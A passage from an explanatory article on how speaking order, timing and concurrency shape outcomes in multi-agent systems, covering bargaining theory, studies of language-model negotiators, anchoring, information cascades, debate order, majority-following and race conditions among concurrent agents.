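| 3 | Opening proposer | 0.910 |
| 4 | Other agent | 0.181 |
| 9 | Opening proposer | 0.730 |
| 10 | Other agent | 0.343 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.526 |

An operator who caps the talks at ten rounds to save time therefore gives the second speaker an advantage, at least if both agents reason this far ahead. Tossing a coin before the final round to decide who proposes would remove it, since each agent could then expect half.

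### Private deadlines

Agents often keep their deadlines secret. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed two agents that divide a fixed amount and can make or accept offers at any moment. An agent gets nothing if its deadline passes without a deal. They proved that rational agents wait until the earlier of the two deadlines, when the agent that has run out of time gives the other the whole amount.

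Neither agent gains by making a serious offer before it has to, because any earlier offer reveals weakness. Suppose A must start its job by noon and B by three o'clock, and at eleven A offers B half the available time. B can infer that A's deadline is probably close and that waiting will bring a better offer. If B accepts, A learns that B was probably under pressure too and that A offered too much.

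The result requires firm deadlines and agents that follow this reasoning to its conclusion. Users still have reason to be careful about what they put in an agent's instructions. An agent that bargains in free text may mention that its user needs an answer by noon, and a patient opponent could exploit that information alone.

### Conceding on a timetable

Designers of negotiating software usually gave it simpler strategies. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described agents whose offers move from an opening price to a limit as time passes. At time t, an agent with deadline T has conceded a fraction

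c(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/β)

of the distance between the two prices. The constant k is the fraction it concedes at the start, and β determines when the rest follows. If β is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early. If β is below 1, it holds firm and concedes near the deadline, a style that negotiators call "Boulware" after a General Electric executive known for refusing to move from his offers.

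Suppose a buyer opens at 40 and will pay up to 100, while a seller opens at 100 and will accept as little as 40. Both have ten rounds, and k = 0 for both. The buyer concedes late, with β = 0.5, so its offer in round t is 40 + 60(t/10)². The seller concedes early, with β = 2, so it asks 100 − 60√(t/10).

| Round | Buyer's planned offer | Seller's planned price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 73.2 |
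| 3 | 45.4 | 67.1 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 57.6 |
| 6 | 61.6 | 53.5 |

In Faratin and colleagues' scheme, an agent accepts when the other's last offer is at least as good as the one it was about to make. If the seller speaks first in each round, it reaches round 6 ready to ask 53.5 and accepts the buyer's 55.0 instead. If the buyer speaks first, it is the one that accepts in round 6, at the seller's 57.6. Either agent therefore does 2.6 worse by speaking first, whereas in Rubinstein's game speaking first is an advantage. When each agent concedes matters much more than who speaks first, because the agent that concedes late gets at least 70 percent of the 60 units at stake in both cases.

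Two agents that concede early would settle near the middle in round 3, while two that concede late would take until round 8 to reach about the same price. If something stopped the talks after round 7, the late pair would have no deal, even though their last offers were only 1.2 apart.

### How long language models bargain

Language-model agents have no built-in timetable, and their prompts don't always mention the cost of delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured how well they handle it. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for a supply contract, for up to ten rounds. The seller produced each unit for 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The prompts stated both agents' discount factors, using one of four pairings that ranged from 0.9 for both to 0.4 for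 one and 0.9 for the other. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself.

Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian benchmark, a calculation of how fully rational agents would play given what each knows and can infer from the other's offers. In the benchmark, the agents agree immediately if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts immediately, and one with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round 2. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

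| Agents | Talks that reached a deal | Average rounds | Possible gain achieved, ignoring delay | Possible gain left after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

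The strongest models wrote better contracts than the weakest, but they took longer, and the two groups did equally well after accounting for losses from delay. Differences within a group were larger. GPT-5.2 kept 76.9 percent of the possible gain after delay, while Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds on average, kept 50.8 percent.

The loss of about a third depends on the discount factors Liang and Xu chose. They call the discounted figure a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds and the delay may barely affect a company. Delay does matter if a person has to approve every offer or if a job can't start until the talks end.

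Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. On average they proposed 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which is too much for one type of buyer and too little for the other. Agents that could exchange only numbers took 3.15 rounds, slightly longer than those that could also write messages. Talks lasted 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, and 4.02 rounds when the prompts left discount factors out. Telling agents that delay reduces the value of a deal therefore makes them settle sooner, though still well after the benchmark.

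Patience affected the split in the direction that theory predicts, but less strongly. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40.2 percent of the gain, compared with about 13 percent in the benchmark. With the factors reversed, they got 70.9 percent instead of about 91. Who proposed first made almost no difference, as buyers got 54.1 percent when they went first and 52.8 percent when they went second. Rubinstein's formula, which ignores the buyer's private information, predicts an average gap of about 8 points across the four pairings, rather than 1.3. The choice of model mattered far more than who proposed first, as buyers averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

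In Rubinstein's game, more patience always brings a larger share. Liang and Xu found exceptions when they varied the discount factor written into one agent's prompt and scored the result with its user's true discount factor. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt also said 0.9. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt made them less patient than their users, probably because they settled sooner and delay would have used up the extra gain from holding out.

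### Opening prices

The order of proposals hardly affected those supply contracts, but an opening offer can still pull the final price towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark called AgoraBench. Three language models each bargained to buy a camera. In one condition the seller opened at $550, in another at $520, and in the third the buyer named the first price.

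| Buyer | Average price after a $550 opening | Average price after a $520 opening | Average price when the buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 lowered the final price by between $5 and $15. Two of the buyers paid even less when they opened the talks, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it opened than in either other condition. An agent that opens with a poor offer can anchor the price at a worse level for itself. The test covered one product and three models that Google has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

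Oh and colleagues also saw buyers lower their own offers. One GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, then $475 and $450, then returned to $480 before agreeing. Software that enforced monotonic concession would have rejected both lower bids.

More recent work suggests that anchoring persists. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents on both sides post prices that others can accept. The first price varied widely from run to run. Agents on the same side had to beat that price to get a deal, so their offers stayed near it. But the other side's opening offers also clustered around it, though the rules didn't require this. A chance difference in one agent's first message can therefore shift the offers of agents that have not yet acted.

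Evidence from trade in real goods is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. Software picked agents at random to post, make an offer or close a deal, and no person intervened. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of three parallel comparison runs, some employees had the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Across all four runs, the median price was $12, and Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

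Opening prices may account for some of that difference. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the instruction had no significant effect. But sellers who named higher prices may have had better goods, and Anthropic did not vary who made the first offer, so the project can't separate anchoring from the quality of the goods or the skill of the model.

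### First to reply

A buyer with several possible sellers also has to decide when to stop waiting for offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time.

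Businesses gained an advantage from replying early, when the agent had nothing to compare them with, rather than from their position in the search results. When Bansal and colleagues varied the position of three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage of speed over quality. However, they base this on how often agents chose each proposal by order of arrival, which doesn't establish that the later proposals were better. If the offers were equally good, taking the first would not harm the customer. A separate experiment gives indirect evidence of harm. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues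 suggest that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the proposal experiment with newer models, but recent tests have examined how agents choose when they can see all the options at once. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and presented each choice in two orders. Five small open-weight models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed the paper's test for paying attention to the options, and nearly all of them responded to price.

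Position still matters when the options are hard to tell apart. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which concentrates on the small models GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had agents choose between software tools. When the two listings were identical, the first-listed tool's share of choices was about 72 points higher, though Claude tended to pick the second. Both small GPT models were among the eight most price-sensitive in Kireyev's hotel test, so the same model can weigh real differences and still use position to break a tie. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that shopping agents are strongly biased towards the options they see first.

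### Collecting offers in a window

If agents compare options reasonably well side by side but tend to take the first one that arrives, a protocol can hold back all the offers until a fixed time. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued for this approach in finance in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Stock exchanges generally process orders one at a time, so traders spend heavily to be a fraction of a millisecond faster than their rivals. Under the proposed batch auctions, an exchange would instead collect sealed orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second, then execute them together at a single price. Being slightly faster than a rival would then help only if the interval ended after the faster order arrived and before the slower one did. Otherwise, traders would have to compete on price.

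The shared server with ten units can also collect requests for one minute and then pick the combination with the highest total value. A and C then always run, which raises the average total from 14.5 to 15. Waiting is worthwhile only if a minute's delay reduces the jobs' value by less than about 3 percent. However, the server has to rely on what users tell it their jobs are worth.

How long a buyer should keep a window open depends on how fast offers improve. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100, the first comes at once and another follows every minute, and each minute of waiting costs the buyer 4. The lowest of n offers averages 40 + 60/(n + 1). Including the cost of waiting, the buyer pays an average of 70 for the first offer, 64 for the best of two, 63 for the best of three and 64 for the best of four. Waiting for ten offers would raise the average to about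 81, more than taking the first.

The same buyer could do even better without a window by accepting the first offer below about 62 and otherwise waiting. It would then pay about 58 on average, including the cost of delay. Taking the first acceptable offer is a sound strategy when the agent knows what a good price is and refuses anything worse. But it rewards speed, since a seller that asks 60 and replies first beats one that asks 45 and replies second. With the window, this buyer pays about 5 more on average, but sellers have no reason to compete on response time.

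Waiting also hurts sellers, because each has to keep its offer open until the window closes, which ties up capacity it could promise to someone else. An offer that arrives late is lost unless the protocol carries it into the next window. If sellers can see one another's offers, they may all hold back until the last second, so the offers should stay sealed.

When the window closes, ordinary software can rank offers that differ only in price or delivery time, without favoring those at the top of the list. If a language model has to weigh less tangible qualities, the protocol can present the offers in several random orders and check whether the choice changes. Kireyev similarly showed every pair of hotels in both orders to keep position effects out of the estimates.

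Two bargaining agents can also use this kind of window. Each submits a sealed opening offer, and software reveals both at once. Neither offer can then anchor the other, but the agents may start further apart and need more rounds to agree.

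## Speaking order and majority pressure in group decisions

Even when all the agents want the same thing, an opening vote can influence later votes, much as an opening price can influence later offers. Suppose eleven agents investigate a server failure and must decide whether to undo the latest update or restart the database. Only one remedy will fix the fault, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each agent has read a different set of logs, and each set points to the right remedy with probability 0.7. If the agents vote one at a time and see the earlier votes, the first few can settle the decision.

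### How two votes can settle the rest

Agent 1 has only its own logs, so it votes based on them. If agent 2's logs support the opposite choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and agent 2 also votes based on its own logs. The first two votes therefore show what both agents found.

Suppose both vote to undo the update, but agent 3's logs point to the database. Agent 3 has two signals for undoing the update and one against, all equally reliable, so the update is to blame with probability 0.7. Agent 3 votes to undo it, as it would have done if its logs had pointed to the update. Agent 4 therefore learns nothing about agent 3's logs from that vote and is in the same position as agent 3 was. Agent 4 and every later agent also follow the first two votes. Economists call this an information cascade. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural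 Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described it independently.

The first two votes are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. This repeats with each new pair until one pair agrees, so a long line of voters settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 percent. When all the agents vote at once, every set of logs contributes to the result.

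| Number of agents | Wrong majority when they vote in turn | Wrong majority when they vote at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 16.6% | 12.6% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 101 | 15.5% | below 0.01% |

Adding voters to the line soon stops helping, because the extra agents only repeat earlier votes. On average, a line of eleven uses the evidence of only about 3.4 agents. If agents toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, a vote reveals less about the voter's logs, and the error rate in a long line rises to about 24.7 percent.

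A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. Two matching votes are right with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84.5 percent. An agent whose own logs are more reliable than that would vote against the cascade if those logs contradicted it, and later agents that knew how reliable the logs were would take its vote into account.

### When the order of the votes decides

Order can also matter when the agents have no facts left to discover. Suppose three agents must choose a time to take a shared server down for repairs. Agent 1 prefers morning, then noon, then evening. Agent 2 prefers noon, then evening, then morning, and agent 3 prefers evening, then morning, then noon. Two of the three agents prefer morning to noon, two prefer noon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. This is a voting cycle, in which each option loses to another by two votes to one.

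If the agents vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the agenda, the order in which the options come up.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning or noon | Morning | Morning or evening | Evening |
| Noon or evening | Noon | Noon or morning | Morning |
| Evening or morning | Evening | Evening or noon | Noon |

The option that enters last always wins, so a coordinator that sets the agenda can choose the outcome without voting. In a cascade, by contrast, early votes have the most influence.

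Agents that think ahead can change the result, but the result still depends on the agenda. Under the first agenda, agent 1 can foresee that morning will lose to evening, its least preferred option. If it votes for noon in the first round instead, noon wins that round and then beats evening.

Cycles are uncommon in small groups with unrelated preferences. If each of three agents is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle arises in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6 percent. They are harder to avoid when agents divide something fixed, such as a budget, because any two agents can form a majority and take more from the third.

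### First speakers in language-model debates

Language-model agents often discuss a question in turn before they vote. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested how much speaking order affects such debates. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which spoke either first or last. The agents kept the same order for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the team's answer. The study tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and other subjects.

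| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Team answers that were correct | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| Disagreements that the stronger agent won | 79.8% | 58.8% |

The second row covers the roughly 45 percent of questions on which the two models gave different answers when working alone and the team adopted one of those answers. Alone, the stronger models answered 62.3 percent of questions correctly and the weaker ones 41.3 percent. Debate therefore helped in either order, although speaking last reduced the stronger agent's influence by 21 points.

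The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of facing a majority. When the stronger agent spoke last, it had already read two messages from copies of the same model, which probably agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues did not test the stronger agent in the middle position, which would help distinguish the two effects. The stronger model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models.

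As a remedy, Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger agent to be less agreeable when it spoke last. Its influence rose by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points, about 70 percent of the accuracy lost by speaking last. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised the stronger agent's influence further, but accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 percent, so the weaker agents' objections had some value. The remedy requires the operator to know which agent is stronger. An operator who knows that can let the stronger agent speak first instead, which gave better results than changing its personality.

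Speaking first also helps when there is no right answer. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) reports simulated debates in which two agents took opposite sides on a controversial topic and tried to convince each other. The study was mainly about rudeness, so one agent was abusive in many of the debates. With all three models, the agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. The table shows how often the side in favour won, assuming that every debate had a winner.

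| Model | When it opened | When its opponent opened | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.7% | 32.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% | 33.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57.8% | 37.7% | 47.7% |

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that training models to please users makes them too ready to agree. But both agents in a debate had the same training, so this doesn't explain why the second speaker gave way more often. The second speaker may do so because it has to respond to its opponent's case before making its own.

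### The cost of opening a conversation

Speaking first can be a disadvantage when an agent has information to hide. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to arrange a series of five meetings, each involving three of them. Each agent could see only its own user's 16-slot calendar, and the participants had to exchange messages to find a common slot. Moving an existing errand or meeting incurred a penalty. *CalBench* tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

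Zou and colleagues measured lost privacy by asking each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted only changes towards the truth, in units equivalent to one calendar slot. Agents that spoke first disclosed 4.71 units, about 25 percent more than the 3.78 units the others disclosed. First speakers disclosed more with all seven models, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The first speaker usually has to propose times or rule them out before it knows how much the others will reveal.

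Agents that spoke first did not get better schedules. Their meetings cost 1.84 more on average than in the best possible schedule, compared with 1.86 more for the other agents. The estimates for individual models varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. In a debate, the first speaker tries to win others over to its answer. Here, all the agents were looking for a slot that suited everyone, which may be why speaking first brought no comparable advantage.

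### Majority pressure without evidence

Agents in a cascade follow earlier votes because those votes carry evidence, but language models also follow majorities when the votes carry none. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured this tendency in ten models. The study appeared in Science Advances in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each group began evenly split between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree.

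For nine of the models, a single number, the majority force β, describes how strongly an agent follows the group. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first option minus the share that supports the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If 60 percent of the group support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option with a probability of 55 percent when β is 0.5, about 60 percent when β is 1, and 77 percent when β is 3. A small lead therefore shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

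Even in a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). If each of N agents chooses once, about N × e^(−2β) of them pick the other option, which is fewer than one only if β exceeds ½ ln N. This value is the study's threshold for consensus, about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is between 1 and this threshold, a lasting majority supports one option but a few agents keep dissenting, and the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the size of the group.

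To reach consensus, agents in larger groups need a stronger tendency to follow the majority, but for most models this tendency weakens as the group grows. Each model therefore has a group size beyond which its agents rarely reach consensus.

| Model | Release | Estimated limit on group size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | About 1,000 |
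| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

Groups of 50 agents built on weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not reach consensus in any of the 20 attempts. The newest of the ten models tested dates from June 2024, two years before the study appeared in Science Advances. The limit on group size generally rose with a model's score on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that current models could agree in larger groups, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test any.

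When the options were meaningful words, "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

Such agreement is useful when agents only need to make the same choice, such as which file format to use. But the groups started evenly split and neither option was better, so chance in the order of updates and the models' outputs decided which one won. When the options are meaningful, discussion can also lead a group to choose differently from how its members would choose alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen individual biases, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size.

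Agents that join a group temporarily can also have a lasting effect on it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a simulation in which 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 ordinary ones. The group adopted the newcomers' view and kept it after they left. This is path dependence as Page describes it, because the final state depends on who was once present. An operator who removes faulty agents from a group may therefore also have to reset the opinions of the rest.

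### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail because its members never pool what they know. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates, X and Y. All four know the same three points in X's favour. Four equally important points favour Y, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three points for X and one for Y, although the full set of points favours Y by four to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

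In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed choices of this kind, including hiring, investment and property decisions, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 trials. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 percent of trials, while those built on the other Claude models did so in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right half the time, so most of the models did worse than chance.

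The agents may have kept decisive facts to themselves, or others may have ignored those facts once a consensus formed. The published scores don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic also didn't report a comparison of speaking orders, so the test is evidence that the agents failed to combine facts, not that the first speaker had an advantage. Speaking order could still make the problem worse. If the first speaker recommends X and lists the three shared points, everyone else can confirm them, and an agent with a single point for Y has little reason to think its point matters.

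### Sealed votes, rotation and random order

Sealed first votes prevent a cascade, because no agent can copy another. In the server-failure example, they cut the error from 15.7 to 7.8 percent, and they take no longer than voting in turn. But the calculation assumes that the agents make mistakes independently, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If all eleven agents gave the same judgement, right or wrong, in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, the error would be about 19 percent even with sealed votes.

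A sealed vote is also a poor way to make the final decision if some agents are much better than others. In Xu and colleagues' teams, the two copies of the weaker model would usually have outvoted the stronger agent, and accuracy would have been close to the weaker model's 41 percent. In the hiring example, all four agents would vote for X. Such groups need to talk after the first vote, and in the hiring example the agents should also submit sealed lists of facts before anyone recommends a candidate. Together, the four lists would contain all the points in Y's favour.

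Sealing the first answers doesn't remove every effect of order, because the software must still list them in some order when it reveals them. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which independently written views had more influence when they appeared later in the text. The software can reduce this effect by giving each agent the list in a different order. Sealed votes don't resolve a voting cycle either. If each of the three agents votes for its favourite repair time, the result is a three-way tie, and the tie-breaking rule determines the time.

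Under rotation, the agents take turns speaking first. In a series of calendar meetings, this would spread the loss of privacy evenly among them, though the total would stay the same. It also evens out the advantage of speaking first in repeated debates. But agents can predict their turns, so an agent could hold back a contentious proposal until its turn to speak first. Rotation can also reduce accuracy. A team that alternated between the two orders Xu and colleagues tested would average 67.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent if the stronger agent always spoke first.

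A random order is harder to exploit. Based on the averages in Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates, tossing a coin for the opening turn would give the side in favour a nearly even chance of winning with each model. A random agenda would give each repair time a one-in-three chance. This makes the procedure fair on average, but each result still depends on the order as much as before. With Llama 3.1, for example, the side that opens still wins about two debates in three.

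The server-failure example shows how large this dependence can be. If seven of the eleven sets of logs support the right remedy and four support the wrong one, agents that all vote at once always choose correctly. If they vote in turn, 16.4 percent of the possible orders produce a cascade towards the wrong remedy, even though the evidence is the same.

An operator who can't use sealed votes can repeat the decision in several random orders and compare the answers. With these logs, five runs would include at least one wrong answer 59 percent of the time, which would show the operator that the result depends on order. The most common answer across the five runs would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. The agents must start each run without any memory of the earlier ones, or the first answer could influence the rest.

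## Decisions made on out-of-date information

In the server-failure example, the logs stayed the same while the agents voted. On a live system, one agent can read a file or setting and another can change it before the first agent acts. The first agent may then act on out-of-date information, known as a stale read. Stale reads often lead to races, which are faults where the result depends on which of several uncoordinated steps takes effect first. Order also decides who gets compute on the ten-unit server, but the operator chose that queue and can explain it to users. Nobody chose to let order decide the result of a race, and the agents may never find out that it mattered.

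### Why language-model agents are exposed

Any program can act on an out-of-date value, but an agent that reasons for minutes between reading and acting is far more likely to do so. The agent keeps using the old value until it reads again or software tells it about the change.

Suppose other agents change a certain file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The probability that it changes within t minutes of a read is 1 − e^(−t/10). A program that acts 10 milliseconds after reading the file has an out-of-date copy about once in 60,000 attempts. An agent that thinks for three minutes between reading and acting has an out-of-date copy 26 percent of the time. Agents also read many files. If this one relies on five such files, the probability that at least one has changed is 78 percent.

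### Two successful agents and a faulty release

Lyu and colleagues recorded a race of this kind in their Kubernetes test. A faulty release had left three services (geo, profile and reservation) running the wrong image, which is the packaged program that the cluster runs. A repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the right image. A release agent had to check which image geo was running and use the same one to create a canary, a trial version of geo that later receives a small share of live traffic.

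| Time | Step | What the repair agent knows | What the release agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | Repair agent lists the services | Three services have the faulty image | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 s | Release agent reads geo's image | No change | Geo runs the faulty image |
| 6.1 s | Release agent creates the canary with that image | Its list is now out of date, as it lacks the canary | Still correct |
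| 8.2 s | Repair agent fixes the three services on its list | Still lacks the canary | Out of date, as geo now runs the right image |

Both agents reported success, but the canary had the faulty image. It raised no alarm because it was not yet running any copies. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent users to the canary.

The agents would have avoided this by taking turns. If the repair agent had gone first, the release agent would have copied the right image. In the other order, the repair agent would have found four faulty services and fixed them all. A concurrent run is serializable if it ends as though the agents had run one after another in some order. This run was not serializable, because neither order could have produced its final state.

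Reading again just before acting would have helped only the repair agent. At 6.1 seconds geo was still running the faulty image, so the release agent would have copied the same thing. The repair agent's list had been wrong since 6.1 seconds, and a fresh list just before 8.2 seconds would have included the canary.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. This is slightly overstated, because the repair agent's closing check did list the canary, but the agent decided that it was outside the incident. A more careful model might have looked at the canary's image, though whether that was possible depended on timing. If the release agent had read geo's image early and created the canary after the closing check, the repair agent would have had nothing to notice.

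### Why separate files are not enough

A common precaution is to give each agent different things to change, as Anthropic advises for teams of Claude Code instances. The two agents on the cluster already had separate things to change, since the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one. The fault arose because each relied on something the other was changing.

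The same thing can happen in a codebase. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example in which one agent reads a file of helper functions and, in a second file, writes a new feature that calls one of them. Meanwhile, another agent renames that function. Each agent has changed only its own file, but the new feature now calls a function that does not exist.

Separate working copies would not prevent this either. They stopped the two writers in Mikhalev's test from committing each other's files, but git combines changes to different files without checking whether the code works together. A test run after the merge would probably find the missing function, but it would miss the faulty canary unless someone had written a check that compares the canary's image with geo's.

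Dividing the work can rule out both faults only if no agent reads anything that another might change. This is hard to ensure when agents search whole repositories, and it was impossible on the cluster, where the release agent's task was to copy something that the repair agent had to change.

### Lost updates

A stale read can also cause an agent to overwrite another agent's work. Suppose a file records that a team has $100 left, and two agents read it. One spends $30 and writes 70, and the other spends $20 and writes 80. The file ends at 70 or 80, depending on who writes last, but the team has only $50. In a lost update like this, the later write erases the earlier one, and neither agent gets an error message. The agents could avoid it by telling the server how much to subtract instead of writing a new total, because subtractions give the same result in any order.

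*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives an exact definition of a "structural race condition". Two agents read version v of the same item, and each prepares a change. Both save their changes as updates to version v, and neither rereads the item after the first save. The definition uses only reads, saves and version numbers, so software can detect the fault from a log without judging whether the final text makes sense.

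S-Bus is a program that sits between the agents and their shared text. It records which version of each item an agent has fetched, and rejects the agent's edit if any of those items has changed since. The agent then has to read again and redo the work.

In Khan's test without this check, four agents wrote to the same item at once, and some of their work disappeared silently in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment with 40 contributions per trial, all 40 survived with the check and only ten survived without it, as expected if the last of four writers overwrote the other three each time. In a third test, where agents planned data-processing systems, 590 of 639 saves without the check came from agents whose view of the shared text was out of date, compared with none of 638 saves with the check.

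The check covers only what an agent fetches through S-Bus, and agents often use material they fetched several steps earlier. On one workload, only 26.1 percent of the items agents used in a step showed up as fetches in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8 percent of the items agents reported using. But agents also reported items they had not used, and Khan estimates the true coverage was below 70 percent.

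A text can contradict itself even when every contribution is saved. When several agents wrote to one shared text, a language model judge found contradictions in every text produced with the check and in 85.6 percent of those produced without it. Without the check, overwriting deleted some of the agents' work, including some of the contradictions. When each agent wrote its own item and only read the others', the judge rated every result as coherent, whether the agents had read fresh or stale versions. A stale read can cause errors, but how often it does depends on the task.

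### How quickly overlaps multiply

Suppose several agents each change 3 randomly chosen files in a project of 100. The first agent leaves 97 files untouched, so the second avoids an overlap with probability (97 × 96 × 95) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.912. The third agent has to avoid six files, the fourth nine, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that no two agents change the same file.

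| Number of agents | Number of pairs | Chance that at least two change the same file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 24.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 61.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 98.9% |

The chance that any one pair overlaps stays at 8.8 percent, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. With ten agents, about four pairs overlap on average.

Conflicts are more likely when reads are counted too. Suppose two agents each read 20 random files before either makes a change, and each then changes three of the files it has read. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one agent changes a file the other has read, and a 27 percent chance that both do, as in the canary case.

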